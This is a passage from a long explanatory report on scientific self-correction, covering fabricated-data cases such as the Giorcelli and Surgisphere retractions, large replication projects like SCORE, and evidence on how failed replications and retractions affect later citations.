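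### Italian managers in America

In 2019 Michela Giorcelli, an economist at the University of California, Los Angeles, published a paper in the *American Economic Review* about a programme that trained Italian managers in the 1950s. She found that productivity gains lasted longer at firms that sent managers to the United States than at firms that only bought American machines, according to Retraction Watch's *Journal’s investigation into paper finds modern text in images* (2026). By her account, budget cuts had arbitrarily restricted the programme to five provinces, so firms that had applied from other provinces were a natural comparison group.

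Davide Cantoni, an economic historian in Munich, searched for the archives. In *The Long-Term Effects of Management and Technology Transfers*, Cantoni (2026) reports that he could not find the records on participating firms or any sign that the programme was limited to certain provinces. According to Ansell (2026), in *Performing the Social Sciences*, Cantoni thinks about 360 managers travelled, not the 1,275 in the paper. Monza, one of the five supposed provinces, was not a province in the 1950s.

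The journal started investigating in early 2025 and forwarded Cantoni's concerns to Giorcelli, who responded with images of what she said were the original documents. The images made her position much worse. Ansell describes one typed letter that had straight margins on both sides, even though the number of characters per line varied. A standard typewriter of the period couldn't produce this, because it gives every character the same width and can't stretch a line to meet the right-hand margin. Each character also had the same small blemishes every time it appeared. Cantoni matched the characters to "1942 Report", a free computer font from 2001 that imitates an old typewriter.

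The editor hired a font specialist, who concluded that nine of the ten images contained at least some text from the digital era, and that someone had probably replaced text in the tenth. The editor also traced the original sources for two images and found that neither matched what Giorcelli supplied. The Daily Bruin's *Economics journal retracts UCLA professor’s article, citing evidence authenticity issues* (2026) reports these findings from the journal's retraction notice of 1 December 2026. Giorcelli contests the retraction. UCLA has announced no finding, and its rules set a six-year limit on misconduct investigations, with exceptions. The American Economic Review (2026) published Cantoni's comment and the retraction in the same issue, nearly two years after its inquiry began.

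The usual checks in economics would have missed the problem. Monasterio (2026) points out in *Como fui enganado por Michela Giorcelli* that data and code can be available and reproduce perfectly without raising suspicion. Monasterio saw Giorcelli present the work around 2016 and later called it magnificent in a lecture. Ansell observes that economists at such talks generally argue about whether the comparison between firms is fair. In doing so, they assume the archive contains what the speaker says it does.

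### Surgisphere

On 22 May 2020, *The Lancet* published a study of 96,032 COVID-19 patients in 671 hospitals. In the study's data, patients who had taken hydroxychloroquine or chloroquine, two malaria drugs that many countries were then testing, were more likely to die. The data came from Surgisphere, a small US company whose founder, Sapan Desai, was one of the four authors. Within days, the World Health Organization paused the hydroxychloroquine part of its own trial.

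Researchers whose trials had stalled had good reason to read the paper carefully. The study reported more deaths in Australia than the country had officially recorded by that date. Surgisphere blamed the discrepancy on a hospital assigned to the wrong continent. On 28 May, more than a hundred scientists signed an open letter listing further problems. Patients on different continents had implausibly similar illnesses and habits, and the average doses were higher than US guidance recommended. The signatories asked for the data, or at least an independent audit.

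Desai's three co-authors commissioned an audit, but Surgisphere refused to give the auditors the full dataset, citing confidentiality agreements with its clients. On 4 June, thirteen days after publication, the three retracted the paper because they could no longer vouch for the data. The *New England Journal of Medicine* retracted another paper based on Surgisphere's data the same day.

### Where the time went

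| Case | Published | First public challenge | Retraction | Longest wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fujii's trials | From 1991 | 2000 | From 2012 | 12 years from challenge to inquiry verdict |
| Codeine report | 2006 | 2008 | 2026 | 18 years from challenge to falsification finding |
| Amyloid paper | 2006 | 2022 | 2024 | 16 years before any challenge |
| Honesty pledge | 2012 | 2020 | 2021 | 8 years before any challenge |
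| Italian managers | 2019 | 2026 | 2026 | About 6 years before the journal's inquiry |
| Surgisphere | May 2020 | May 2020 | June 2020 | About a week |

Better forensic methods would have helped most with the amyloid paper, the honesty pledge and the Italian study, which drew no public objections for years. Publishing the raw material sooner would have helped with two of them, since people found signs of fabrication in the insurance spreadsheet once they could open it, and inspection discredited the supposed archive documents. With Fujii and the codeine report, specialists had identified a serious problem within a few years but lacked an institution willing to investigate properly.

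Surgisphere's paper was detected quickly, but its immediate effect on treatment can't be the only reason, because the codeine report changed medical advice around the world and stood for twenty years. Two other differences seem more important. First, critics could compare Surgisphere's figures with public death counts, whereas the most damaging number in the codeine case was in an unpublished toxicology report. Second, Surgisphere's co-authors accepted that they had to show the data were real, and withdrew the paper when they couldn't. Koren and Fujii only had to reply to their critics, who then had to prove that the data were false without access to the records.

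## How long does it take replication to expose a false finding?

Exposing a false positive that came from real data usually takes new data. Social scientists began collecting new data to replicate studies on a large scale only in the 2010s, and their results have appeared two to seventeen years after the original findings were published.

### From doubts to verdicts

Psychologists have complained since the 1970s that journals prefer positive results. In 2011 Joseph Simmons, Leif Nelson and Uri Simonsohn, who later ran the blog Data Colada, showed how easily p-hacking can turn almost any idea into a significant result. To estimate how many published findings were false, other researchers had to repeat published studies.

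| Project | Papers tested | Published | Results | Years from publication | Replicated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology | 100 | 2008 | 2015 | 7 | 39% |
| Laboratory economics | 18 | 2011–2014 | 2016 | 2–5 | 61% |
| *Nature* and *Science* | 21 | 2010–2015 | 2018 | 3–8 | 62% |
| SCORE | 164 | 2009–2018 | 2026 | 8–17 | 49% |

The difference in replication rates between psychology and economics may mean little. The economics rate of 61% comes from only 18 experiments, so it is compatible with a true rate from about 36% to 83%. In SCORE, economics had the lowest replication rate of six fields (42.5%) and education the highest (63.1%), but the differences were well within what chance could produce.

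SCORE, the largest of the four, tried to replicate 274 claims from 164 papers in 54 journals (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026, *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*). Counted by paper, 49% of the attempts gave a significant result in the original direction, 40% no significant result, and nearly 10% a significant result in the opposite direction. The median correlation fell from 0.25 in the original papers to 0.10 in the replications. The square of a correlation is the share of the variation in one quantity that goes with variation in the other, so the typical effect shrank from about 6% of the variation to about 1%.

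Some shrinkage was inevitable because the programme tested only positive results, and results that pass a significance threshold tend to be overestimates. The success rate ranged from 29% to 75% across the programme's 13 measures. The highest figure comes from pooling the new and original data, which counts the original result as evidence for itself.

SCORE published these results in April 2026, about 8 years after the newest papers it tested and 17 years after the oldest. The programme began in 2019, so for a paper from 2018, nearly all of the wait was the time SCORE took to design, review, run and publish the replications. This 8-to-17-year range depends on which years SCORE sampled, so it doesn't measure how long a false finding usually survives. For most papers the wait has not ended, because the replicators started work on only 198 of the 1,500 eligible papers and finished 164.

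### Twenty-three years on one gene

Before whole-genome scans became cheap, researchers looking for the genetic causes of depression picked a plausible "candidate gene" and compared it in patients and healthy people. In 1996 a European team reported that a less active version of the gene SLC6A4, which affects how cells take up serotonin, was more common among 454 people with mood disorders than among 570 people without them (Yong, 2019, *A Waste of 1,000 Research Papers*). In 2003 Avshalom Caspi and colleagues reported in *Science* that the variant raised the risk of depression in people who had experienced stressful events. Dryden (2017), writing for Washington University in St. Louis, counted about 100 further studies of that idea.

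The first failed replication came in 2005, according to Slate Star Codex's *5-HTTLPR* (2019), a psychiatrist's account of the episode. In 2009 a meta-analysis, which pools the results of earlier studies, found no interaction between the gene and stress. But *The serotonin theory of depression*, a review of the evidence, lists two later meta-analyses, of 54 studies in 2011 and 81 in 2014, that found an interaction with p values far below 0.001. A reader in 2014 could reasonably have concluded that the evidence was mixed but mostly favourable.

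Pooling studies can't correct for results that were never published. Laramie Duncan and Matthew Keller reviewed a decade of psychiatric research on interactions between candidate genes and environments. They found that 96% of the first reports of an interaction were significant, but only 27% of replication attempts were. The failed replications had larger samples than the successful ones.

In 2019, Richard Border, Keller and colleagues ran the decisive test. They examined the 18 most-studied candidate genes for depression, using data from up to 443,264 people in a single analysis. They found no clear evidence that the variants this research had focused on affected depression, directly or in combination with trauma or poverty. By then, researchers had published at least 450 studies of SLC6A4 alone. The test came 23 years after the first claim, 16 years after the claim about stress and 14 years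 after the first failed replication.

Small samples largely explain the delay. The median study in Duncan and Keller's review had 345 participants. The strongest single genetic signal for depression known in 2019 was so weak that a study would need about 34,000 people for an 80% chance of detecting it. With 345 people, the chance of a significant result is about 6%, compared with 5% if the gene has no effect. Hundreds of studies of that size could provide almost no evidence about effects that small, whatever their results.

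Border's team used a simulation to test the objection, raised by defenders of candidate genes, that very large studies measure depression and stress too crudely. Even if a coin toss had decided half of the diagnoses and half of the trauma histories, the team would almost certainly have detected effects large enough for the small studies to detect. The same data showed clearly that childhood trauma raises the risk of depression. The test did not cover every claim about the gene, such as its supposed role in insomnia, but it removed the main reason for believing those claims.

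Keller hoped it would be the "final nail in the coffin", according to the University of Colorado Boulder's *Do depression genes exist* (2019). But *Time moderates the interplay between 5-HTTLPR and stress on depression risk*, a later meta-analysis of 22 studies, again reported a significant interaction. *Molecular Mechanisms of Depression*, a review from November 2025, still describes the 2011 meta-analysis as strong evidence, though it mentions two that found no effect. As of 2019, at least one company was selling a test that used SLC6A4 to help doctors choose antidepressants.

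### Why replication comes late

Replication takes time and money that researchers would often rather spend on their own ideas, and journals may not want the result. Zimmer (2026), in the *New York Times*, reports that the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell failed to replicate an AI paper and that a journal rejected her report because it lacked novelty. Even a famous claim can go decades without an independent check. Archaeologists discovered a camp at Monte Verde in Chile in 1976 and dated it to about 14,500 years ago. Almost fifty years passed before an independent team repeated the work and reported, in March 2026, that people had lived there between 4,200 and 8,200 years ago. The original researchers dispute this finding.

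When a paper's data are missing, researchers can't start by checking the original analysis, which is cheaper than replicating the study. Data were available for 24% of SCORE's papers, but the share varied widely by field. *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences* (Miske, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) reports that data could be obtained for 54% of papers in political science and 39% in economics, but only 3% in education. Analysts could sometimes rebuild a missing dataset from public sources. They then got approximately the published result for only 38% of papers, compared with 91% where the authors had shared both data and code, according to the Center for Open Science. A failure with a rebuilt dataset could be due to the authors' mistake or the analysts' own, so it seldom shows whether the original analysis was wrong.

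When someone does run a replication, how much a single failure proves depends on the study's *statistical power*, its chance of detecting a real effect. Suppose that a finding has an even chance of being true and that, if it is true, the real correlation is 0.10, the median in SCORE's replications. SCORE's original studies had a median of 206 participants. A replication of that size would detect the effect only about 30% of the time. It would therefore fail 70% of the time if the finding were true and 97.5% of the time if it were false (the other 2.5% are false positives in the right direction). After a failure, the probability that the finding is true is

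0.70 / (0.70 + 0.975) ≈ 42%

After the replication, the probability that the finding is true is still close to 50%. With 545 participants, the median in SCORE's replications, power rises to about 65%, and a failed replication lowers the probability to about 27%. Getting it below 10% would take more than 1,000 participants.

SCORE's replications had a median power of 99.6% to detect effects as large as those the original studies reported. A failed replication is therefore strong evidence that the published effect was too large, but much weaker evidence that there is no effect.

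Delay also makes replication results more ambiguous, because the world changes in the meantime. Tyner and colleagues cite a 2009 experiment on American political behaviour that used President Obama as its subject. Someone repeating it today could use Obama again or the current president, and if the result differs, the original researchers can plausibly blame that choice.

### What researchers suspect before anyone checks

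Researchers can often tell which findings are doubtful long before anyone replicates them. Two teams collected forecasts for SCORE. In the repliCATS project, small groups estimated the chance that a claim would replicate, discussed it and then estimated again. In Replication Markets, participants traded assets whose value depended on the outcome of a replication, and the price served as the forecast. The Center for Open Science reports that the two methods were 76% and 78% accurate.

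Those figures are for the best-performing version of each method. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science papers* (Mody and colleagues, 2026) compares forecasts with the results of 37 replications and reports a median accuracy of 73% for the markets and 68% for the groups. The repliCATS data include 38 ways of combining individual judgements, and the top scorer probably did better than the rest partly by luck. About 70% is a safer estimate, and it fits earlier work. *Predicting replicability* (Twardy, 2021) reports that markets were 73% accurate across 103 replications from four older projects.

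Forecasters don't need much expertise to do better than chance. *Laypeople Can Predict Which Social-Science Studies Will Be Replicated Successfully* describes an experiment in which 233 people without a doctorate in psychology predicted whether 27 prominent findings would replicate. They were right 59% of the time, and 67% when they also learned how strong the original evidence was. Apparently, some findings that fail to replicate are implausible on their face, and others rest on evidence that looks weak in the original paper.

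Forecasters recorded their doubts some four to seven years before SCORE published its replication results. *repliCATS-SCORE* describes forecasts for 4,000 claims from a programme that it dates to 2019–2022. This doesn't prove that anyone had the same doubts when the papers first appeared, because by 2019 the forecasters knew how badly earlier replication projects had gone, which a referee in 2009 did not know.

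A forecast that is wrong more than a quarter of the time is also not enough to declare a particular paper unsound. Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes* that a replication is much more informative. Forecasts are more useful for deciding what to replicate. If half of all findings fail to replicate, and forecasters are right 70% of the time both about those that fail and about those that replicate, then 70% of the papers they doubt will fail. Replicators who started with those papers would find more failures for the same money. SCORE's automated forecasts were less reliable than its human ones.

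### Have reforms since 2018 helped?

The newest papers SCORE tested are from 2018. More journals now require authors to share data and code, and some rerun the analysis before publication. The Center for Open Science suggests that newer papers may therefore hold up better than the ones it tested.

*Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* (Brodeur, Mikola and colleagues, 2026) rechecked 110 articles from leading journals that require authors to share data and code. More than 85% of the claims were reproducible. When the team analysed the data in other reasonable ways, 72% of the significant estimates stayed significant in the same direction, and the median effect was 99% of the published one. An earlier version, *Mass Reproducibility and Replicability* (2024), says the articles came out from 2022 onwards and cites older studies in which only 14% to 43% of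 papers were reproducible.

The improvement is probably smaller than that comparison implies. The older studies used varying definitions, and many of the papers they examined lacked usable data or code. Among SCORE's papers from 2009–2018 that came with both, 77% reproduced precisely and 91% at least approximately, close to the newer result. Miske and colleagues found that authors shared data more often as the decade went on, but among the papers they could test, newer ones were no more likely to reproduce than older ones. The reforms have therefore more clearly increased the number of papers outsiders can check than the accuracy of the analyses.

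Replicators can also check findings sooner when authors share their code. Brodeur's team released its first results in April 2024, little more than two years after the oldest article it checked was published. It had found coding errors in about a quarter of the studies, though not all of the errors affected the conclusions. In the serious cases, authors had duplicated observations on a large scale or mislabelled who had received the treatment. Without shared code, those errors could have gone undetected for as long as the ones in SCORE's older papers.

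But most of these checks reuse the original data, so they can't reliably expose a chance result or a competent fabrication. There is much less evidence on replication itself. Tyner and colleagues found no significant trend in replication success by year of publication between 2009 and 2018, and tested nothing newer. The US National Institutes of Health plans to fund replications of key ideas and start a journal for the results. Jeremy Berg, a former director of one of its institutes, told Zimmer that this won't by itself make universities value such work when they hire and promote. Until someone collects new data for a large sample of recent papers, nobody can say whether they replicate more often than older ones. SCORE took seven years to do that for 164 papers.

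## Are findings that fail to replicate cited more?

It is doubtful that papers whose findings fail to replicate generally attract more citations than papers whose findings hold up. One study of 80 papers found that they do, but larger samples have not confirmed it. There is better evidence that a paper loses few citations in the years after a replication fails. Most later papers that cite the original don't mention the failure.

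### A gap of 153 citations

Both claims are well known largely because of Serra-Garcia and Gneezy's *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* (2021), which covers 80 papers from the three older replication projects: 41 in psychology, 18 in laboratory economics and 21 from *Nature* and *Science*. Each paper had been the subject of a prediction market before its replication. Half of the findings failed to replicate.

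Serra-Garcia and Gneezy counted each paper's citations on Google Scholar up to the end of 2019. On average, papers that failed to replicate had 153 more citations in total than those that replicated, and about 16 more per year. After the replication results came out, the yearly gap narrowed by 1.2 citations, with a standard error of 0.9, which is indistinguishable from no change. In a large sample of papers that cited a study after it had failed to replicate, they found that only 12% acknowledged the failure or other contrary evidence.

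Newswise, which distributes press releases, carried a garbled version of the result, saying that papers that fail to replicate are "cited 153 times more because the research is interesting". The 153 is a difference in the number of citations, not a multiple. About 20,000 papers cited the 80 papers studied, or roughly 250 for each. Averages of 330 for the failed papers and 177 for the others would produce a gap of 153, so the failed papers probably had less than twice as many citations. The original paper's description of replicable papers as "cited 153 times less" is open to the same misreading. The word "because" is also wrong, since Serra-Garcia and Gneezy write that their results provide no evidence about causes.

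### Do larger samples show the same gap?

A few heavily cited papers can dominate an average. Only eight of the *Nature* and *Science* papers failed to replicate, so a single paper with 2,000 citations would add 250 to their average. The estimated gap was largest in those two journals, although the differences between the three projects were not significant. Papers in *Nature* and *Science* then received around 40 citations a year by the standard journal measure, compared with 3 to 6 in the psychology journals. The pooled gap of 16 citations a year is therefore a poor estimate of the gap for a typical psychology paper.

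The size of the gap also depends on statistical adjustment. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy note that citations are only slightly related to replication results when the three projects are pooled without adjustment. Their main adjustment, which compares papers within the same project, is reasonable because *Nature* and *Science* papers attract far more citations than psychology papers and also replicated more often (62% against 39%). Simple pooling could therefore hide a gap that exists within each project. The gap also persisted in 36 versions of their regression, but those versions use largely the same papers, so they can't show whether it would appear in other papers.

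The citation gap nearly disappears in psychology. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy acknowledge that the difference is small and not significant in the psychology project on its own. Arslan (2019), in *Revised*, compared 99 papers from that project and found that those that replicated had 0.4% more citations than those that failed, with a p value of 0.98. A moderate gap is still possible, because the margin of error runs from about a third fewer citations for the papers that replicated to about 50% more.

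Dougherty and Horne (2022) found a similar result in a larger test, *Citation counts and journal impact factors do not capture some indicators*, which combined 190 replication attempts from eight sources and covered original papers in 27 journals. If anything, papers with more citations were slightly more likely to replicate, but the analysis favoured no relation by about 13 to 1. The sample is less tidy than the earlier one. About half of it comes from the same psychology project, and in some of the other sources the replicators chose which papers to test, perhaps because those papers were famous or looked doubtful.

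The pattern may reverse in other fields. *Visualization toolkits for enriching meta-analyses through evidence maps* reports that in cancer biology, fully replicated studies were cited more in patents and policy documents than studies that replicated only partly or not at all. These citations may follow different patterns from those in research papers.

SCORE would allow a better test, because it covers twice as many papers as Serra-Garcia and Gneezy had, and the Center for Open Science has made the data public. But its labels for whether a finding replicated are unreliable. Van Aert, van Assen and López-Nicolás (2026), in *Evaluation of replication success*, studied the usual ways of judging whether a replication succeeded and concluded that one original study and one replication, at typical sample sizes, often don't contain enough information for a firm verdict. Nearly 95% of the effects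 in SCORE had only one replication.

Mislabelled papers make a real citation gap look smaller. Suppose unreplicable papers average 200 citations and replicable ones 100, but a fifth of the papers in each group belong in the other. The "failed" group will average 0.8 × 200 + 0.2 × 100 = 180 citations, and the "replicated" group 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 200 = 120, so the gap shrinks from 100 to 60. Some of the studies that found no difference could have missed a modest one for this reason. These studies do show that a high citation count is no evidence that a finding will replicate.

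### Do referees accept weaker evidence for interesting results?

Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that referees and editors may accept weaker evidence for an interesting result than for a dull one because the interesting result will attract attention. The prediction markets lend this some support. Traders could often tell which findings would fail to replicate, and the findings they doubted had more citations. Referees have similar expertise, so they could presumably have noticed the same weaknesses.

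Traders and referees are not perfectly comparable, because the traders bet after publication, when researchers knew more about p-hacking and failed replications. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy also could not examine the manuscripts that journals rejected. Without those manuscripts, nobody can tell whether journals would have rejected a dull paper with equally weak evidence.

Interesting findings could also fail to replicate more often even if referees treat every paper alike, because surprising ideas are less likely to be true. Suppose every study has an 80% chance of detecting a true effect and uses the usual significance threshold of 0.05. If half of ordinary ideas are true, about 94% of the positive results about them will be correct. If only a tenth of surprising ideas are true, 64% will be. To make the two groups equally reliable, referees would have to require a p value below about 0.006 for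 surprising ideas, and authors would need larger samples to keep the same chance of detecting an effect.

Dougherty and Horne argue that novel claims need more evidence than others, but they found slightly weaker evidence in the journals most likely to publish such claims, those with high impact factors (a measure of how often other papers cite a journal's articles). They took about 300,000 significant results from a public dataset, which another researcher had compiled by running software on psychology and neuroscience papers. They scored each result from 0 to 1 for how strongly it supported a real effect. The typical score fell from about 0.90 in the journals with the lowest impact factors to 0.87 in those with the highest.

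This fits the idea of a trade-off, but the difference is tiny, and the software could not distinguish a paper's central tests from incidental ones. Dougherty and Horne also examined how surprising each finding in the psychology project was, as rated by the replicators. The more surprising findings tended to come from journals with higher impact factors. They also tended to fail to replicate more often, but the evidence for that second link was inconclusive.

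*Registered reports* could help separate the two explanations. In this format, the journal reviews the design and decides whether to accept the study before anyone has collected the data, so an exciting result can't sway the referees. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy recommend the format for that reason. If surprising ideas failed to replicate just as often in registered reports as elsewhere, after allowing for sample size and p-hacking, lenient refereeing would be less plausible. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy also propose printing the handling editor's name on each paper and asking that editor for comment if the finding later fails to replicate.

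### How much do citations fall after a failure?

Several researchers have used the psychology project to measure how a failed replication affects a paper's citations. *Is Psychological Science Self-Correcting?* (von Hippel, 2022) followed 98 articles published in 2008 whose replications were published in 2015. Compared with a successful replication, a failed one reduced citations by 5% to 9% on average, which was not distinguishable from zero. *The Effect of Replications on Citation Patterns* (Schafmeister, 2021) examined 95 of the project's replications and also found little evidence that citations adjusted. Because the two analyses use almost the same papers, they provide little independent confirmation of each other.

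Readers may not have noticed which papers had failed to replicate, since the project emphasised its overall replication rate. Arslan therefore looked at how often the original authors, who would surely have known the outcome, cited their own papers. Self-citations did not differ significantly between papers that replicated and papers that did not, either before or after 2015.

*Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology* (Clark, Connor and Isch, 2023) provides the best evidence that failure does reduce citations. It covers 228 psychology papers that had failed to replicate, several times as many failures as any one earlier project. Clark, Connor and Isch modelled how each paper's citations normally rise and fall with age, then checked whether citations dropped below that curve after the failure. The average drop was 14%, from 24.1 citations a year to 20.8.

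The drop also grew with time. Their main model implies that five years after the failure, a paper would be receiving only about half its expected citations, although another version of the model implies a loss closer to a fifth. They estimate that a study needs about 100 papers that failed to replicate for an 80% chance of detecting the immediate drop. The psychology project had only about 60, so the studies that relied on it could easily have missed an effect of this size.

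However, Clark and colleagues had no comparison group of papers that replicated or that nobody had tested. In the 80-paper study, after the replication projects came out, the failed papers received about 9 fewer citations a year than Serra-Garcia and Gneezy's model predicted from their age, and the papers that had replicated received about 8 fewer. An analyst with only the failed papers could have mistaken nearly all of that decline for a penalty for failing to replicate. Clark and colleagues used a more flexible curve, which reduces this problem, but they acknowledge that something else, such as growing criticism of older research methods, could have caused part of the fall.

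A stronger design would combine a large sample with matched papers that nobody had tried to replicate. SIPS's *Do Replications Influence the Impact of Original Claims?* (2026), the abstract of a conference talk, describes such an analysis, based on a library of more than 1,000 replications from several fields.

In economics, *Do Negative Replications Affect Citations?* (Coupé and Reed, 2022) had already used matched papers on a smaller scale. Coupé and Reed started with 204 studies that someone had replicated or reanalysed, and searched about 112,000 other papers for ones with nearly the same citations in each year before the replication appeared. For example, a study with 2, 5 and 8 citations in successive years would match a paper with 2, 6 and 7 more closely than one with 1, 4 and 10, though all three total 15.

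Coupé and Reed then compared each study's later citations with those of its matches. Studies that a replication had refuted did no worse, relative to their matches, than studies whose replications had positive or mixed results. In their preferred analysis, the estimated effect of a refutation ranged from 0.4 fewer citations a year to 1.7 more. They found no loss of citations over five years either.

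But their method couldn't have reliably detected a loss as small as the one Clark and colleagues reported. Famous papers are hard to match closely, so most of the matched studies had few citations. They averaged only 8 to 20 in total by the time the replication appeared, so a 14% fall would typically amount to less than one citation a year. Coupé and Reed put the chance of detecting a loss of one a year at 64% at best. But they would almost certainly have detected a loss of two a year, so their results rule out a large loss for these papers.

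Ankel-Peters, Fiala and Neubauer (2023), in *Is Economics Self-Correcting?*, looked at much more prominent papers. They studied 56 comments that the *American Economic Review* published from 2010 to 2020, each challenging an earlier article in the journal. In 46 cases (82%), the original article received more citations per year after the comment than before it. But citations of successful economics papers often keep rising for years, so comparing the trends before and after the comment is more useful. Of the 40 articles with enough data, 23 had significantly slower citation growth after the comment, but citations declined for only five.

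Some of those slowdowns may be due to the comments, and others to the articles' age. Citations to the 20 most-cited originals followed much the same pattern as citations to other articles from the same issues, which suggests that the comments made little difference. Not every comment refuted its target, but the result was similar for the comments that Ankel-Peters and colleagues judged too important to leave out when citing the original.

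Together, these studies make a large and rapid loss of citations unlikely, but they don't rule out a loss of 10% or 15%, or a larger one that builds up over many years.

### Why few citing papers mention the failure

A steady citation count would matter less if most citing papers mentioned the failed replication, but they do not. Von Hippel found that fewer than 3% of articles citing the original psychology studies also cited the replication attempt. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy's figure of 12% is compatible with this, because they counted any acknowledgement of contrary evidence, whatever its source, and looked only at papers whose findings had failed to replicate.

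Economists are little better at citing criticism of the articles they cite. Ankel-Peters and colleagues found that comments criticising published articles received an average of 7 citations a year, compared with 74 for the original articles. In three leading journals, including two that specialise in surveying research for other economists, only 41 of 205 references to the original articles came with a reference to the comment. Even the original authors, who certainly knew about the criticism, cited the comment only 12% of the time when they cited their own article in later work.

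Some of these omissions are defensible. A replication usually tests one result, and a later paper may cite the original for another result or for its method. Researchers may also know about a replication and reject its conclusion. *Citation Patterns Following a Strongly Contradictory Replication Result* (Hardwicke et al., 2021) studied four psychology findings that large multi-laboratory replications had contradicted. Most papers citing the originals did not cite the replication. Of the papers that cited the replication but still treated the original favourably, about half explicitly defended the original.

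The economists whom Ankel-Peters and colleagues surveyed often disagreed in the same way. Commenters and original authors gave very different answers about how much of the original contribution survived. An outsider who read both sides might reasonably be unsure whether the finding had failed.

That can't excuse the many papers that don't mention the dispute, since their readers can't judge it. Von Hippel recommends that authors cite replications alongside the original finding and that search engines rank replications higher. The *American Economic Review* has taken a smaller step. After seeing an earlier version of Ankel-Peters and colleagues' paper, its editor told them that an original article's web page would now link to any new comment on it.

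## Why do retracted papers keep being cited?

A retraction is a much clearer warning than a failed replication, and on average it cuts a paper's yearly citations by about half or more. But researchers keep citing the paper, and more than nine in ten of these later citations don't mention the retraction. Most of these researchers probably don't know about it, because they often work from saved copies and databases that don't show the notice.

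### How often do later citations mention the retraction?

Hsiao and Schneider (2022), in *Continued use of retracted papers*, studied the 7,813 retracted papers that PubMed, the main US index of biomedical research, listed in August 2020. Other articles had cited these papers 169,434 times. Hsiao and Schneider collected 48,134 *citation contexts*, the sentences or table cells that contain a citation, from open-access articles. Of these, 13,252 came from articles published after the year of the retraction, and only 722 of those (5.4%) acknowledged the retraction.

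They found the 722 by searching near each citation for words such as "retract" and "withdraw" and for references to the retraction notice, then checking the matches by hand. This method would miss an author who called a result fabricated without using any of those words. But citations appeared in much the same parts of articles before and after retraction, mostly the introduction and discussion, which suggests that authors were using the papers as they always had.

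In *Propagation of Error*, Cor and Sood (2022) examined about 74,000 citations, made up to August 2016, of 3,029 retracted articles from all fields. At least 31% of the citations came a year or more after the retraction. Cor and Sood had 256 of these later citing articles read, and 234 (91%) contained no mention of a problem with the retracted work. Of 87 articles that cited a paper before its retraction or in the same year, 98% contained no such mention. The share of citing articles that mentioned a problem therefore rose from about 2% to 9% after retraction.

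One example is a 2005 paper reporting that human stem cells can spontaneously turn cancerous in the laboratory. Its authors retracted it in August 2010, after they failed to replicate the result and other evidence pointed to contaminated cell cultures. By then it had more than 375 citations. By January 2022 it had gained over 400 more, most of them with no mention of concerns. One article cited it a year after the retraction to warn other scientists about the danger.

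Some uncritical citations of retracted papers don't spread a false claim. Of 100 retraction notices that Cor and Sood sampled, 39 listed plagiarism or duplicate publication as a major reason, and a copied result can be sound. An author may also cite a discredited paper only to show that a topic has attracted interest. Citing it this way still adds to the paper's apparent authority, but does less harm than citing it as evidence.

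Authors are much more likely to mention a retraction if it was a public scandal. In 1998 *The Lancet* published a paper by Andrew Wakefield and colleagues that linked the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine to autism. The journal partly retracted it in 2004 and fully retracted it in 2010. *Assessment of Citations of the Retracted Article by Wakefield et al* reports that 38% of the works that cited Wakefield's paper in 2005–2010 documented the partial retraction. In 2011–2018, 72% documented the partial or full retraction, so more than a quarter mentioned neither, even though the paper is one of the best-known frauds in medicine.

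### How much does a retraction reduce citations?

Furman, Jensen and Murray (2012), in *Governing knowledge in the scientific community*, compared retracted biomedical papers with papers published just before and after them. According to The Scholarly Kitchen (2012), a blog about academic publishing, they studied 677 retractions and found that yearly citations fell by 65% relative to these comparison papers, with a drop of 50% in the first year and 72% by the tenth.

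Later studies with controls found similar effects. Cor and Sood estimated that citations fell by nearly 50%. In *Self-correction in science* (2022), Kühberger, Streit and Scherndl followed more than 3,000 retracted papers from five years before retraction to five years after. Citations to the retracted papers fell from an average of about 5 a year to 2, while citations to matched papers rose from 4 to 5.

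Monthly counts show that retracted papers lose citations gradually. *Assessing the impact of retraction on the citation of randomized controlled trial* reports that citations of 218 retracted trials dropped by 23% in the month after retraction and by a further 1.9% in each of the next 24 months, for a total loss of about half after two years. Trials by authors with many retractions, whose cases tend to get more publicity, lost 48% of their citations at once. Citations of the other trials did not drop immediately and would have fallen by about a third after two years.

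These results are compatible with the high share of citations that come after retraction. Suppose a paper receives 5 citations a year for two years, and a retraction then cuts the rate to 2 a year. Two years after the retraction, 4 of the paper's 14 citations (29%) will have come since the retraction. Six years after it, 12 of 22 (55%) will have, even though the retraction prevented most of the citations the paper would otherwise have received in those six years.

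The share therefore depends heavily on how quickly journals retract papers and how long researchers then wait to count the citations. It was 47% in *Analysis of Retractions in Nursing from Publications Between 2000 and 2024*, which counted from a year after retraction, and 56% in the preliminary results of *Citations After Retraction* (Hartley Belmar, 2025). *Citations of microRNA Biomarker Articles That Were Retracted* found that 30% of the cited papers had more citations after retraction than before. None of these results shows that retraction had no effect.

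The choice of comparison can also hide the effect of a retraction. In 2010 Neale, Dailey and Abrams reported that retracted biomedical papers had about as many later citations as their controls, which seems to contradict the 65% fall. Jeffrey Furman explained in a comment at The Scholarly Kitchen that papers later retracted tend to start with more citations than their controls. If a retracted paper falls from 10 citations a year to 4 while its control stays at 4, the later counts are identical, but the retracted paper has lost 60% of its citations. Furman's team measured that change, while the 2010 study compared only the later totals.

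### Why a late notice prevents little

A study of trials by Zatollah Asemi, an Iranian nutrition researcher, is harder to reconcile with the others. In 2019, Hugo Studd, Alison Avenell, Andrew Grey and Mark Bolland reported concerns about 172 of Asemi's papers to the journals that had published them. According to Retraction Watch's *Black marks on published papers don’t change citation rates, new study finds*, the journals retracted 23 of the papers, issued expressions of concern about 38, attached some other notice to 41 and left 70 unmarked. On average, the notices came five years after publication.

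In 2026 Studd and colleagues reported that citations peaked 45 to 65 months after publication and then declined in much the same way whether or not a paper had a notice. They found little evidence that any type of notice reduced the citation rate.

Retracted papers keep being cited partly because the typical retraction notice appeared when the paper's citations were already at their peak. If never retracted, a hypothetical paper would receive 2, 5, 8, 10, 11, 9, 7, 5, 4 and 3 citations in its first ten years, or 64 in total. If a retraction prevents 60% of all later citations, it prevents more of them the earlier it comes.

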